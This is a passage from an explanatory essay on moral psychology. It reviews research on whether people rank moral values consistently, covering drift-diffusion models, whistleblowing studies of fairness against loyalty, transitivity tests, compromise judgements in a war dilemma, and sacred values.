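The drift rate is the average speed at which the balance moves. If the threshold is 10 units of evidence, she decides in about one second at a drift rate of 10 units a second, and in about two and a half seconds at 4 units a second. With slow drift, the noise is also more likely to push her to the other threshold. A more cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer even when her preference is clear. The model fits both choices and response times, so it can distinguish between caution, weak preferences and slow reading, all of which delay an answer. Reading and other steps outside the decision took an estimated 1.0 seconds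 for actions and 0.8 seconds for traits.

The researchers ranked each student's foundations by questionnaire score and estimated a drift rate for every pair of ranks. Drift was faster when the two foundations were further apart in rank, so students decided more easily between their first and fifth than between their first and second. When the gap was the same, drift tended to be faster for foundations the students valued more. It was faster for first against second than for second against third, although first against third and second against fourth did not clearly differ. Students therefore often chose more quickly between two values they cared about strongly than between two they cared little about, even though choosing between strongly held values might seem harder.

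The researchers consider this evidence for distinct foundations. They argue that the drift rates should differ in this way if each foundation is a separate mental representation with its own strength. Similar rates across all the foundations would have counted against the theory.

But the model compared ranks, such as first against second, and any five kinds of thing that people value to different degrees could produce the same pattern. Someone choosing between foods would probably decide faster if she much preferred one of them, but that wouldn't show that each food has its own innate mental system. The pattern could also come from a single moral concern, because people who judged every vice by how much harm it does would still decide quickly when one seemed much more harmful than the other. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* found that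 the same kind of drift-diffusion model fitted both moral choices and choices about what people perceived. So although a good fit is useful evidence about how people choose, it is weak evidence about how many moral foundations they have.

### What a choice between phrases leaves out

The shares also depend on the phrases used. The researchers matched these for how positive or negative the words are, which helps, but a word's emotional tone is only a rough guide to how serious the behaviour is. Most people would call cruelty a serious wrong, whereas many would not consider promiscuity wrong at all. Part of care's lead over purity may come from such differences in seriousness.

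The phrases also don't usually describe a value conflict. A person can treat everyone equally and also put her family before herself. If she picks "treat everyone equally", we don't know whether she would refuse to favour her brother over a stranger.

### Fairness against loyalty in whistleblowing

Whistleblowing forces people to choose between fairness and loyalty, and Waytz and colleagues examined it in five studies with people recruited online. In the first, 83 people said how willing they would be to report the seven offences described earlier. The researchers combined each person's questionnaire ratings and forced choices into a single score for valuing fairness over loyalty.

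This score correlated with willingness to report at 0.28, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The separate ratings of fairness and loyalty did not significantly predict willingness. These results fit the idea that the priority between two values matters more than how strongly a person endorses either, but a study of 83 people is too small to establish it.

Waytz and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by having 142 people write short essays arguing either that justice matters more than loyalty or the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to report was 4.98 after the justice essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (*d*). When they repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays and the questions as unrelated studies, *d* was 0.36. The essays made the most difference when the culprit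 was a close relative (4.44 against 3.56 in the first experiment) and almost none when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37).

The circumstances had larger effects than the essays. In the first essay experiment, average willingness to report an offender fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.00 for a close relative. Even among people who had just argued for loyalty, it ranged from 2.91 for using and selling marijuana to 6.33 for a fatal stabbing. People seem to weigh how serious the offence is against how close they are to the culprit, so neither value always wins. However, a stabbing also involves harm, and selling marijuana may not seem to treat anyone unfairly.

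Two other studies came closer to real behaviour. In one, 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported rated the influence of fairness on their decision at 7.98 and that of loyalty at 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. But people may have come up with these reasons after deciding.

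In the other study, 157 online workers wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw poor work that they believed another worker had done. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that this person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies (4.36 versus 3.72 out of 7, *d* = 0.37). However, the person was a stranger, and participants lost nothing by reporting them.

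Later experiments cast some doubt on the effect of the essays. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays in two experiments, with 393 and then 192 participants. In both, the fairness group was slightly more willing to report, but neither overall difference was statistically significant. In the second experiment, the essays made a clear difference when participants thought the poor work was a day old (willingness to report was 5.41 after fairness essays and 4.44 after loyalty essays), but no reliable difference when they thought it was a year old.

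The researchers' explanation is that distance makes people think more abstractly and then feel loyal to the whole community instead of the individual culprit. Loyalty can therefore become a reason to report. In their first experiment, they told participants that accepting untrustworthy answers would reflect badly on all the workers, so loyalty gave participants a reason to report and a reason not to.

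In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 United States federal employees, of whom 3,770 had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. They compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had told nobody. The odds of reporting were 1.32 times as high for each extra point on a scale of concern for others, and 0.88 times as high for each extra point on a loyalty scale. For an employee with a 50 per cent chance of reporting, one more point on concern for others would raise the chance to 57 per cent, while one more point on loyalty would lower it to 47 per cent.

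These effects are modest, and the link with loyalty was no longer clearly significant once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Their scale of concern for others also covered commitment to public service and willingness to defend other people's rights, so it measured something broader than fairness. The employees answered after the event, so some may have described their values in a way that justified what they had done.

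The survey also shows why hypothetical answers are a poor guide to conduct. Among employees who had observed wrongdoing, loyalty was the strongest of 14 predictors of what they said they would do in imagined cases. Fear of reprisal also predicted these answers, but not whether they had actually reported the wrongdoing. Doubts about whether an act was serious enough, or whether they had enough proof, made no detectable difference to their hypothetical answers but predicted actual silence more reliably than loyalty did.

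## Does each person have a consistent ranking?

The average shares from the Moral Foundations Conflict Task cannot show whether each participant had their own ranking. If a person's choices don't fit any ranking, it makes no sense to ask where loyalty ranks among their values.

### Why a ranking requires transitivity

Suppose a woman thinks that hurting a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, that betraying the friend is worse than desecrating a grave, and that desecrating the grave is worse than hurting the stranger. She puts harm above loyalty, loyalty above purity, and purity above harm. These judgements violate transitivity, which requires that if she puts harm above loyalty and loyalty above purity, she also puts harm above purity. She can't rank the three values, because whichever she put first, she would put another above it. She also can't give each act a score for wrongness,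 because hurting the stranger would have to score both higher and lower than desecrating the grave.

This is a problem only if she has the same three acts in mind throughout. If the acts vary in severity from one comparison to the next, her answers can form a cycle without being inconsistent.

The classic argument against holding such a cycle is the money pump, which Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) credit to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Suppose the woman had to commit one of the three acts and was going to hurt the stranger. She would pay a little to betray the friend instead, pay again to switch to the desecration, and pay a third time to switch back to hurting the stranger. She would end up where she began, but with less money. Not every philosopher accepts that rational people must avoid cycles. Baumann (2022) argues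 in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

### Why noisy answers make it hard to test

If a researcher asks about each pair of values once, a person with a consistent ranking can still give answers that form a cycle, such as care over loyalty, loyalty over purity, and purity over care. This happens because people misread questions, waver and press the wrong key. Suppose a man ranks care above loyalty and loyalty above purity, but answers against his ranking one time in ten. His answers to the three possible questions will form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. If he ranks seven values, there are 35 sets of three, and on average about three of them will form cycles.

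Random answers can also look like a consistent ranking. Someone who compares three values in pairs, tossing a coin for each answer, will avoid a cycle three times in four. This is less likely with more values. Seven values form 21 pairs, and Wasson and colleagues calculate that only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of answers, or 0.24 per cent, contain no cycle.

Counting cycles doesn't show how close someone is to having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 over 2, her preferences contain one cycle. If she prefers 0 over 101 instead, they contain 100 cycles, although changing one answer would still give her a perfect ranking.

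Researchers therefore ask about each pair many times and estimate how often a person chooses each option. Participants may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends asking unrelated questions between the comparisons to reduce this risk.

### Three models of a consistent person

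If a person's answers vary, a researcher has to decide how much variation is compatible with having a ranking. Three models set different limits on this variation. In all of them, P(x,y) is the probability that the person judges a violation of value x to be worse than a violation of value y. The person has to choose one of the two, so P(y,x) = 1 − P(x,y).

The **weak utility model** assumes one fixed ranking and treats every departure from it as an error. Whenever x is above y in the ranking,

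P(x,y) ≥ 1/2.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to requiring, for any three options x, y and z, that if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ 1/2. The model allows very inconsistent choices, since someone who puts care above loyalty 51 times in 100 satisfies it just as fully as someone who always does.

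The **high certainty model** also assumes one fixed ranking but allows far fewer errors. Whenever x is above y,

P(x,y) ≥ 9/10.

Anyone who satisfies this model also satisfies the weak utility model.

The **random utility model** allows a person to have several rankings. Each time she answers, she draws one ranking from a mixture and follows it without error. P(x,y) is then the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y:

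P(x,y) = sum of p(R) over every ranking R in which x is above y,

where p(R) is the probability of drawing ranking R. It follows that, for any three values,

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This limit holds for any single ranking, where each statement counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If x is above y and y is above z, the first two terms add up to 2, but x must also be above z, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1. If either of the first two statements is false, the total cannot exceed 1. The total for a mixture of rankings is an average of their individual totals, so it cannot exceed 1 either.

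With up to five values, probabilities that satisfy this inequality for every set of three values always fit the random utility model. With seven values, the probabilities must meet further conditions, so researchers check directly whether some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

### A cycle without an inconsistent person

Suppose someone draws equally often on three rankings of care, fairness and loyalty.

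| Ranking she draws | Care beats fairness | Fairness beats loyalty | Loyalty beats care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, fairness, loyalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness, loyalty, care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loyalty, care, fairness | Yes | No | Yes |
| How often | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

Each ranking is transitive, and she follows one of them in each answer. But over many answers, care usually beats fairness, fairness usually beats loyalty, and loyalty usually beats care.

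Care beats fairness two times in three, and fairness beats loyalty two times in three, but care beats loyalty only one time in three. This violates the weak utility model, which requires care to beat loyalty at least half the time if the first two rates are at least half. The random utility model still holds because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum it allows.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give an everyday example with the same figures. A student's supervisor always picks the meeting place on campus nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her preferences about where to meet seem cyclical. Moral priorities could vary in a similar way. A person might put care first after visiting a sick parent and loyalty first after a colleague has let them down.

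The reverse can happen too. Suppose care beats fairness 90 per cent of the time, fairness beats loyalty 90 per cent of the time, and care beats loyalty 70 per cent of the time. These figures satisfy the weak utility model but not the random utility model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. In any mixture of rankings that matched the first two figures, fairness would be above care 10 per cent of the time and loyalty above fairness 10 per cent of the time. Loyalty can be above care only in rankings where at least one of these is true, so at most 20 per cent of the time, but the third figure requires 30 per cent. So neither model is a stricter version of the other.

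The figures in the table can also come from three people who each hold a different one of the three rankings and never depart from it. Each person satisfies all three models. When a researcher pools their answers, two of the three people put care above fairness, two put fairness above loyalty, and two put loyalty above care. This cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, is an aggregation artefact, because it appears in the pooled answers but not in any one person's. The pooled figures are identical to those of the person with changing priorities, so a researcher can't use them to distinguish the two cases.

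Pooling can hide cycles as well. Suppose one person always puts care above fairness, fairness above loyalty and loyalty above care, and another always gives the opposite answers. Neither has a ranking, but every pooled probability is exactly 1/2, which satisfies both the weak utility model and the random utility model. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, makes the general objection that data can pass both tests even if the vast majority of participants are intransitive. The objection also applies to a single person who alternates between opposite cycles, although that seems less likely.

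### The test on 28 people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to moral choices. They tested 28 people on seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants chose between violations of different principles, and the researchers estimated each person's choice probabilities from repeated trials. Wasson and colleagues, who later applied the three models to language models, cite the study as an example of pooling answers across items, conditions or blocks of questions.

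The choices of all 28 people were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. A stricter version of the weak utility model, which allows few errors, like the high certainty model, performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison, which rewards models for fitting the data but penalises them for being flexible enough to fit almost anything, favoured the idea that people have transitive but uncertain preferences, as in the random utility model.

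The participants' choices had some order, but individuals did not apply a single ranking with much certainty. Rankings also differed between people. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues describe "extreme heterogeneity", although Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad.

The agreement about physical care and loyalty may partly reflect how severe the chosen violations were. Wasson and colleagues chose six sets of seven vignettes from the collection by Clifford and colleagues, and each set had one violation of each principle. In all six sets, human raters had judged the physical care violation more wrong than the loyalty violation.

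Differences in how severe the violations are could also explain some of the uncertainty. A person with fixed weights might judge several violations of each principle, some worse than others. If a researcher pools those answers by principle, a mixture of rankings can fit them even though the person's weights never changed. The random utility model describes the variation in the person's choices, but it can't show whether that variation came from changes in their values or only from differences between the acts.

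Pooling also makes the random utility model easier to satisfy. Wasson and colleagues point out that if several sets of probabilities all fit the model, their average must fit too, but the average can also fit when the separate sets do not. For the weak utility model, averaging can turn a pass into a failure or the reverse.

The small sample matters less for conclusions about individuals, because the researchers tested the models on each participant's data. The evidence about any one person depends on how many choices that person made, not on how many other people took part. All 28 participants are also unlikely to have passed by luck, since someone with no ranking would rarely produce a transitive pattern across 21 pairs. But the test allows for some chance variation, so "consistent with" a model means only that the data gave no good reason to reject it.

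The study cannot establish that everybody's moral choices are transitive. If one person in ten had cyclical priorities, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The sample is also too small to show how common each of the 5,040 possible rankings is, or how rankings differ between countries or political groups.

### Are cycles real in other kinds of choice?

Research on choices between gambles gives some reason to think that real cycles exist. Birnbaum looks for them by asking people the same set of questions twice and comparing the complete patterns of answers. A slip that creates a cycle once is unlikely to create the same one again. He reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles designed to provoke cycles. For one set of three gambles, 26 people gave the same cyclical answers both times. Across all 11 sets, he estimated that an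 average of 18 per cent of participants truly had such a cycle of preferences.

In a later experiment based on the same design, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice 60 times. Most of the 22 participants made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober had found much less evidence of cycles when they reanalysed 107 data sets from older research. Only four violated the random utility model to a statistically significant degree, about as many as chance would produce. However, the data combined answers from different people, so opposite cycles could have cancelled out.

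Birnbaum's results show that people can repeat a cycle too reliably for it to be a slip, though the gambles were unusual and choices about money may work differently from moral ones. It would be useful to check whether a person who gives cyclical answers to moral questions gives the same answers again.

### Different ways of asking

Even a person who gives transitive answers to one set of questions may give a different ranking when asked in another way. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on this, with 719 people in total. They used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill one person to save others. The two acts were killing a person directly to save many, and killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few.

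People judged the direct killing to be morally worse when they rated the acts separately, but judged the indirect killing to be worse when they evaluated both together. This happened whether different people did the two tasks or the same people did both. A plausible explanation is that the number of lives saved is hard to judge in isolation but stands out when people can compare two numbers, whereas killing someone directly seems terrible even without a comparison.

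Landy and colleagues also found reversals between other tasks. In a matching task, people typically supply the number that would make two options equal. The direct killing came out as the better act more often in matching than when people chose between the acts or rated them. People who said they trusted their intuitions differed from others in how susceptible they were to these reversals. The researchers conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgements in response to the task instead of reporting a preference they already had.

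Some of the disagreement between the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Conflict Task could therefore come from their formats, since only the Conflict Task shows two options together. But Landy and colleagues did not test the foundations against each other, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

People's moral judgements also shifted with the order in which they read the scenarios, according to a 2012 study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel that Wasson and colleagues cite. This effect can make a person's priorities appear to change even when there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. Researchers can vary the order so that it doesn't favour one value overall, but each person's answers will still vary somewhat for reasons unrelated to her values.

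### Asking again later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated whether the person in each story should sacrifice one life to save others, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66.

On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale, reversing the participant's judgement. Reversals were least common in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs (8 per cent), and most common in the case of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one (20 per cent). The average reversal was 3.6 points, so most were more than small adjustments near the midpoint. But 46 per cent of the participants did not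 reverse their judgement in any of the six cases.

Someone who takes one side nine times in ten will, if asked twice, give opposite answers 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If everyone were equally consistent and nobody chose the midpoint, a reversal rate of 14 per cent would mean that people took their usual side about 92 per cent of the time. For the gas case, the figure would be about 89 per cent. People can therefore be fairly consistent on average and still not fit the high certainty model, which requires them to take their usual side at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair of values.

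Two results suggest that reasoning caused only a minority of the changed answers. This matters because changing an answer for a better reason would hardly count against a person. To investigate, the researchers asked the participants back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. If people had found good reasons to change their minds, their new judgements should have lasted, but those who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions were more likely to reverse it again. In addition, only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about a scenario after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals, though such self-reports may be inaccurate.

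Sacrificial dilemmas are deliberately difficult, so answers to them might be unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, using data that other researchers had collected from 127 people. Depending on the foundation, 13 to 20 per cent of answers to these statements switched between agreement and disagreement over about two and a half years, and 10 to 15 per cent did so over the following year. Purity had the highest rate in both periods.

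Reversals were therefore about as common in the dilemmas after a week as in the questionnaire after a year or more. If most reversals reflected lasting changes in people's values, they should be much more common after the longer intervals. The two sets of questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures fit the idea that people's answers fluctuate around priorities that change slowly, if at all.

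## Do people rank values or strike a balance between them?

In a well-known trolley dilemma, a person can push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers, or refuse and let the workers die. Either choice satisfies one value fully and neglects the other, so the dilemma can't show whether she would have preferred something in between. Many real conflicts allow a compromise. The employee whose friend padded his timesheet could tell her manager that the client has overpaid without naming who was responsible, which would partly serve both the client and the friend.

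In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) call this kind of answer a compromise judgement. They designed a dilemma that allows such answers and used it to test whether people weigh moral values against each other.

### The war dilemma

Participants read about two foreign countries at war. The rulers of country B started the war, and country A is now certain to win. If A fights only with conventional weapons, the war will drag on and many soldiers will die, about half of them from each side. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies. One scenario offered these options:

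| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million |
| 1 million | 5 million |
| 2 million | 3 million |
| 3 million | 2 million |
| 4 million | 0 |

Killing four million civilians results in the fewest deaths, so psychologists would usually call it the utilitarian answer. They call killing none the deontological answer because it respects the rule against harming bystanders. The three options in between are compromises.

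Each participant judged 21 scenarios in random order. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, as trolley dilemmas do, and the others offered up to seven options. The researchers wanted to study intuitions, so they asked participants what felt right, even if the participants thought something else.

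The researchers also varied whether the people at risk had chosen to take part. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In a second version the civilians supported the war, and in a third the soldiers were volunteers. The participants were 1,745 American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant answered the baseline version and one of the other two.

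Of the 1,745 people, 1,237 (71 per cent) chose a compromise at least once. Another 367 gave the same extreme answer all 42 times, and the remaining 141 switched between extreme answers. Careless clicking can't explain the compromises, because in each version, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so at least three times, and compromisers chose a middle option in 58 per cent of the scenarios that had one.

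People also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. In every scenario, people on average saved the largest share of soldiers when the civilians supported the war and the smallest share when the soldiers had volunteered. Most individuals also fit this pattern, with 69 per cent never sparing more members of a group when it was willing than when it was unwilling.

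Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers to estimate the weight of civilian lives, on a scale where 0.5 means civilians and soldiers count equally. The table gives these weights and what the formula implies for the scenario above.

| Version | Weight of civilians | Soldiers saved | Civilians spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 3.6 million | 1.6 million |
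| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.6 million | 2.9 million |

So the weight of a civilian's life depended on the circumstances, as we would expect from Ross's view of moral duties. A researcher who estimated this weight from one version would have predicted the others poorly.

### Why extreme answers don't prove strict priority

People who weigh values against each other can still give extreme answers, so an extreme answer doesn't show that someone gives one value strict priority. Suppose a woman always counts one civilian as two soldiers. If each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, she spares every civilian, because killing the millionth is no more justified to her than killing the first. If each death saves 3.5 soldiers, she considers every death justified and sacrifices them all. Because her weights are fixed, she switches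 from sparing all the civilians to sacrificing all of them when the number of soldiers saved per civilian passes two, and she never chooses a compromise.

She will compromise only if each further death in a group matters more to her as fewer of its members survive. For example, she might accept the deaths of the first million civilians to save 1.5 million soldiers, but not the deaths of the last million to save the same number.

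Someone who spared the civilians in every scenario could be giving civilians strict priority over soldiers, or could value one civilian more than seven soldiers, the largest number in any scenario.

### The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference

The average answers are also ambiguous, because a group split evenly between the two extremes would appear to compromise. The researchers therefore checked whether each person's choices fit a single ordering of outcomes from most to least right. They used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard of consistency from economics.

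The test assumes that if a person picks one outcome when another is available, she considers it at least as right as the other. It also assumes that an outcome is more right than another if it saves more people in one group and no fewer in the other. Her choices violate the axiom if these assumptions, together with transitivity, imply both that *x* is at least as right as *y* and that *y* is more right than *x*.

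Two of the 21 scenarios are enough for an example. The outcomes are in millions, with civilians spared first and soldiers saved second.

| Scenario | People at risk | Available outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million civilians, 6 million soldiers | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| B | 2 million civilians, 7 million soldiers | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose a man chooses (2, 3) in scenario A and (0, 7) in scenario B. He compromises in one and goes to an extreme in the other, but his choices satisfy the axiom because scenario A did not offer (0, 7) and scenario B offered nothing as good as (2, 3) for both groups. He also has an understandable reason to change his answer, because protecting a civilian requires sacrificing more soldiers in scenario B.

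Now suppose he chooses (0, 6) in scenario A and (1, 3) in scenario B:

1. In scenario A he could have had (1, 4), so he considers (0, 6) at least as right as (1, 4). But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), so (0, 6) must be more right than (1, 3).
2. In scenario B he could have had (0, 7), so he considers (1, 3) at least as right as (0, 7). But (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), so (1, 3) must be more right than (0, 6).

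These conclusions contradict each other, because he refused to sacrifice two million soldiers to spare a million civilians, but then sacrificed four million soldiers to spare the same number.

Violations can add up quickly as a person makes more choices, because each new choice can conflict with several earlier ones. Someone who answers all 21 scenarios could commit up to 152 violations. The table compares participants in the baseline version with simulated participants.

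| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: same response to costs as participants on average, otherwise random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: perfectly consistent except for one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: consistent extreme answers, with compromises added at random | 39% | 62% | 3 |

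The figures for all participants overstate consistency, because anyone who always gives the same extreme answer satisfies the axiom automatically. The compromisers provide a better test, and they were more consistent than simulated people who were perfectly consistent apart from one slip. Results in the other two versions were similar. Most people who changed their answers between versions were also consistent within each, which suggests that they applied one set of weights to conscripts, for example, and another to volunteers.

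A person can therefore rank outcomes consistently without ranking values in a fixed order. The man who chose (2, 3) and then (0, 7) did not put the same group, civilians or soldiers, first every time.

### Emotion against calculation

Guzmán and colleagues attribute their results to a "moral trade-off system", an unconscious mental process that assigns weights to the conflicting values, works out which options are available and picks the one that is most right. They present this as a rival to the dual-process theory of the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene.

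According to Greene's theory, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge sets off an emotional alarm, which produces the deontological answer that pushing him is wrong. A separate process compares the harms and benefits and produces the utilitarian answer that five lives matter more than one. The dilemma feels hard because the two processes produce conflicting answers. In a 2012 paper, Cushman and Greene suggested that the most intractable dilemmas arise when such processes produce "absolute demands" instead of preferences that people can weigh. They called this idea speculative and asked for it to be tested.

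If the alarm is an absolute demand, no compromise in the war dilemma should feel right, because every compromise kills civilians without saving as many lives as possible. People should therefore choose one extreme or the other, apart from occasional mistakes. The trade-off system predicts that many people will compromise and that their compromises will be consistent with each other. Most participants did compromise, and they did so far too consistently for the compromises to be mistakes.

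But Greene's theory does not have to include absolute demands. Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, had already tested a version in which people combine emotion and calculation. They scanned the brains of 35 people as they each read 48 dilemmas. For a third of the dilemmas, participants said which option would produce better results, for another third which they would feel worse about doing, and for the rest which was more morally acceptable. The average ratings of results and of feelings each helped to predict how acceptable other participants found the utilitarian option. They found it more acceptable when its results were rated better, and less acceptable when people felt worse about it. It looks as if people weighed results against feelings, although they could only compare two extreme options.

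Greene replied to the war study that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that he had missed the main finding, that the compromises were consistent. They argue that no version of the theory includes a process that would produce this consistency, and that the 2014 version is too vague to predict how many civilians a person would sacrifice. The complaint about vagueness seems fair. But finding that people are consistent doesn't refute a theory that makes no prediction about consistency, and Greene could add a weighing process without giving up the distinction between emotion and calculation.

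Separate evidence supports that distinction. Several studies have found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, give more utilitarian answers than other people. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagining scenes. These contrasting effects are hard to explain if a single process produces both kinds of answer. Unlike the war dilemma, though, they concern where the competing responses come from rather than what people do with them.

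The war study also can't establish that an unconscious optimising system exists, because consistent compromises don't require a complicated mental process. Its researchers argue that no inflexible rule could produce such compromises, and that conscious reasoning could not keep 21 answers consistent because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But if people could choose any number, the rule "always spare half the civilians" would always select the outcome with the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Choices that maximise a single quantity like this satisfy the axiom, and someone could follow the rule consciously while forgetting each scenario before reading the next. The rule can't explain the average answers, however, which changed with the number of soldiers saved per civilian.

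More importantly, the result may not apply to other values. Both sides of the war dilemma consist of human lives, so participants could compare them in the same units, and the scenarios stated the exact number of lives on each side. Loyalty and fairness have no common unit. The 28 people whom Regenwetter and colleagues tested made transitive choices between different moral foundations, but they could not choose a compromise.

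### Values that people refuse to trade

Many moral rules, as worded, allow no exceptions. Bartels, Bauman and colleagues give the biblical commandment against killing as an example in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (2015). The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people make moral trade-offs and why they sometimes refuse to consider them.

Tetlock's value pluralism model, published in 1986, predicts that people avoid trade-offs when they can, because trade-offs are unpleasant and take effort. If someone cares much more about one value than another, she can play down the weaker value and hardly notice the conflict. If both values matter a lot to her, and about equally, she has to think about how much of one to give up for the other. Tetlock asked students to rank a list of values and write down their thoughts on policies that set two of these values against each other, such as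 individual freedom and national security. Students were more likely to discuss the trade-off when they had ranked both values high and close together. The response times in the Moral Foundations Conflict Task fit this model, since participants took longer to decide between foundations they ranked close together.

Tetlock later added that some trade-offs are socially unacceptable. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he, Kristel and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and wrong even to compare with ordinary, or "secular", goods such as money and convenience. Common examples of sacred values are life, justice and loyalty to one's country. Exchanging a sacred value for a secular one is a **taboo trade-off**, and choosing between two sacred values is a **tragic trade-off**.

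In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a child's expensive, life-saving operation or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time before saving the child than if he decided at once, apparently because they took hesitation over money as a sign of bad character. In another version, he could save only one of two children. Participants then thought better of him if he took a long time, apparently because they saw hesitation as wise when both options were sacred.

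This is what we would expect from people who give life strict priority over money, because such a rule makes deliberation unnecessary. But the participants were judging someone else's decision, and a person can condemn the administrator for hesitating and still vote for a health budget that leaves some operations unfunded. Societies routinely limit what they spend to save lives, usually without describing it as a choice between money and a child.

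Some people told Graham and colleagues that they would "never for any amount of money" violate a moral foundation. Some of them may likewise have been refusing to put any price on a moral value.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the participant's own side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, and in others the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

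The material benefit made the deal more acceptable to participants who did not regard the issue as sacred. Among those who did, it increased anger and support for violent opposition, but they objected less when the other side made a painful sacrifice of its own. These results are hard to reconcile with ordinary weighing, in which an extra benefit should never make a deal worse, or with strict priority, under which the other side's sacrifice should have mattered only if it served the sacred value itself. These participants probably took the money as an insult and the sacrifice as a sign of respect. However, the deals were hypothetical, and reacting to a deal with less hostility is not the same as accepting it.

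Higher stakes can also weaken people's refusal to trade one value for another. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied values that people said they would never trade for anything. When asked to think of cases where the benefits might be great enough to justify a violation, many people withdrew the claim that the value was absolute. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the violation was small or unlikely. A rule with strict priority would not allow exceptions for small or unlikely violations. Many people who say "never" may mean that they cannot think of a good enough reason, or that they object to being asked.

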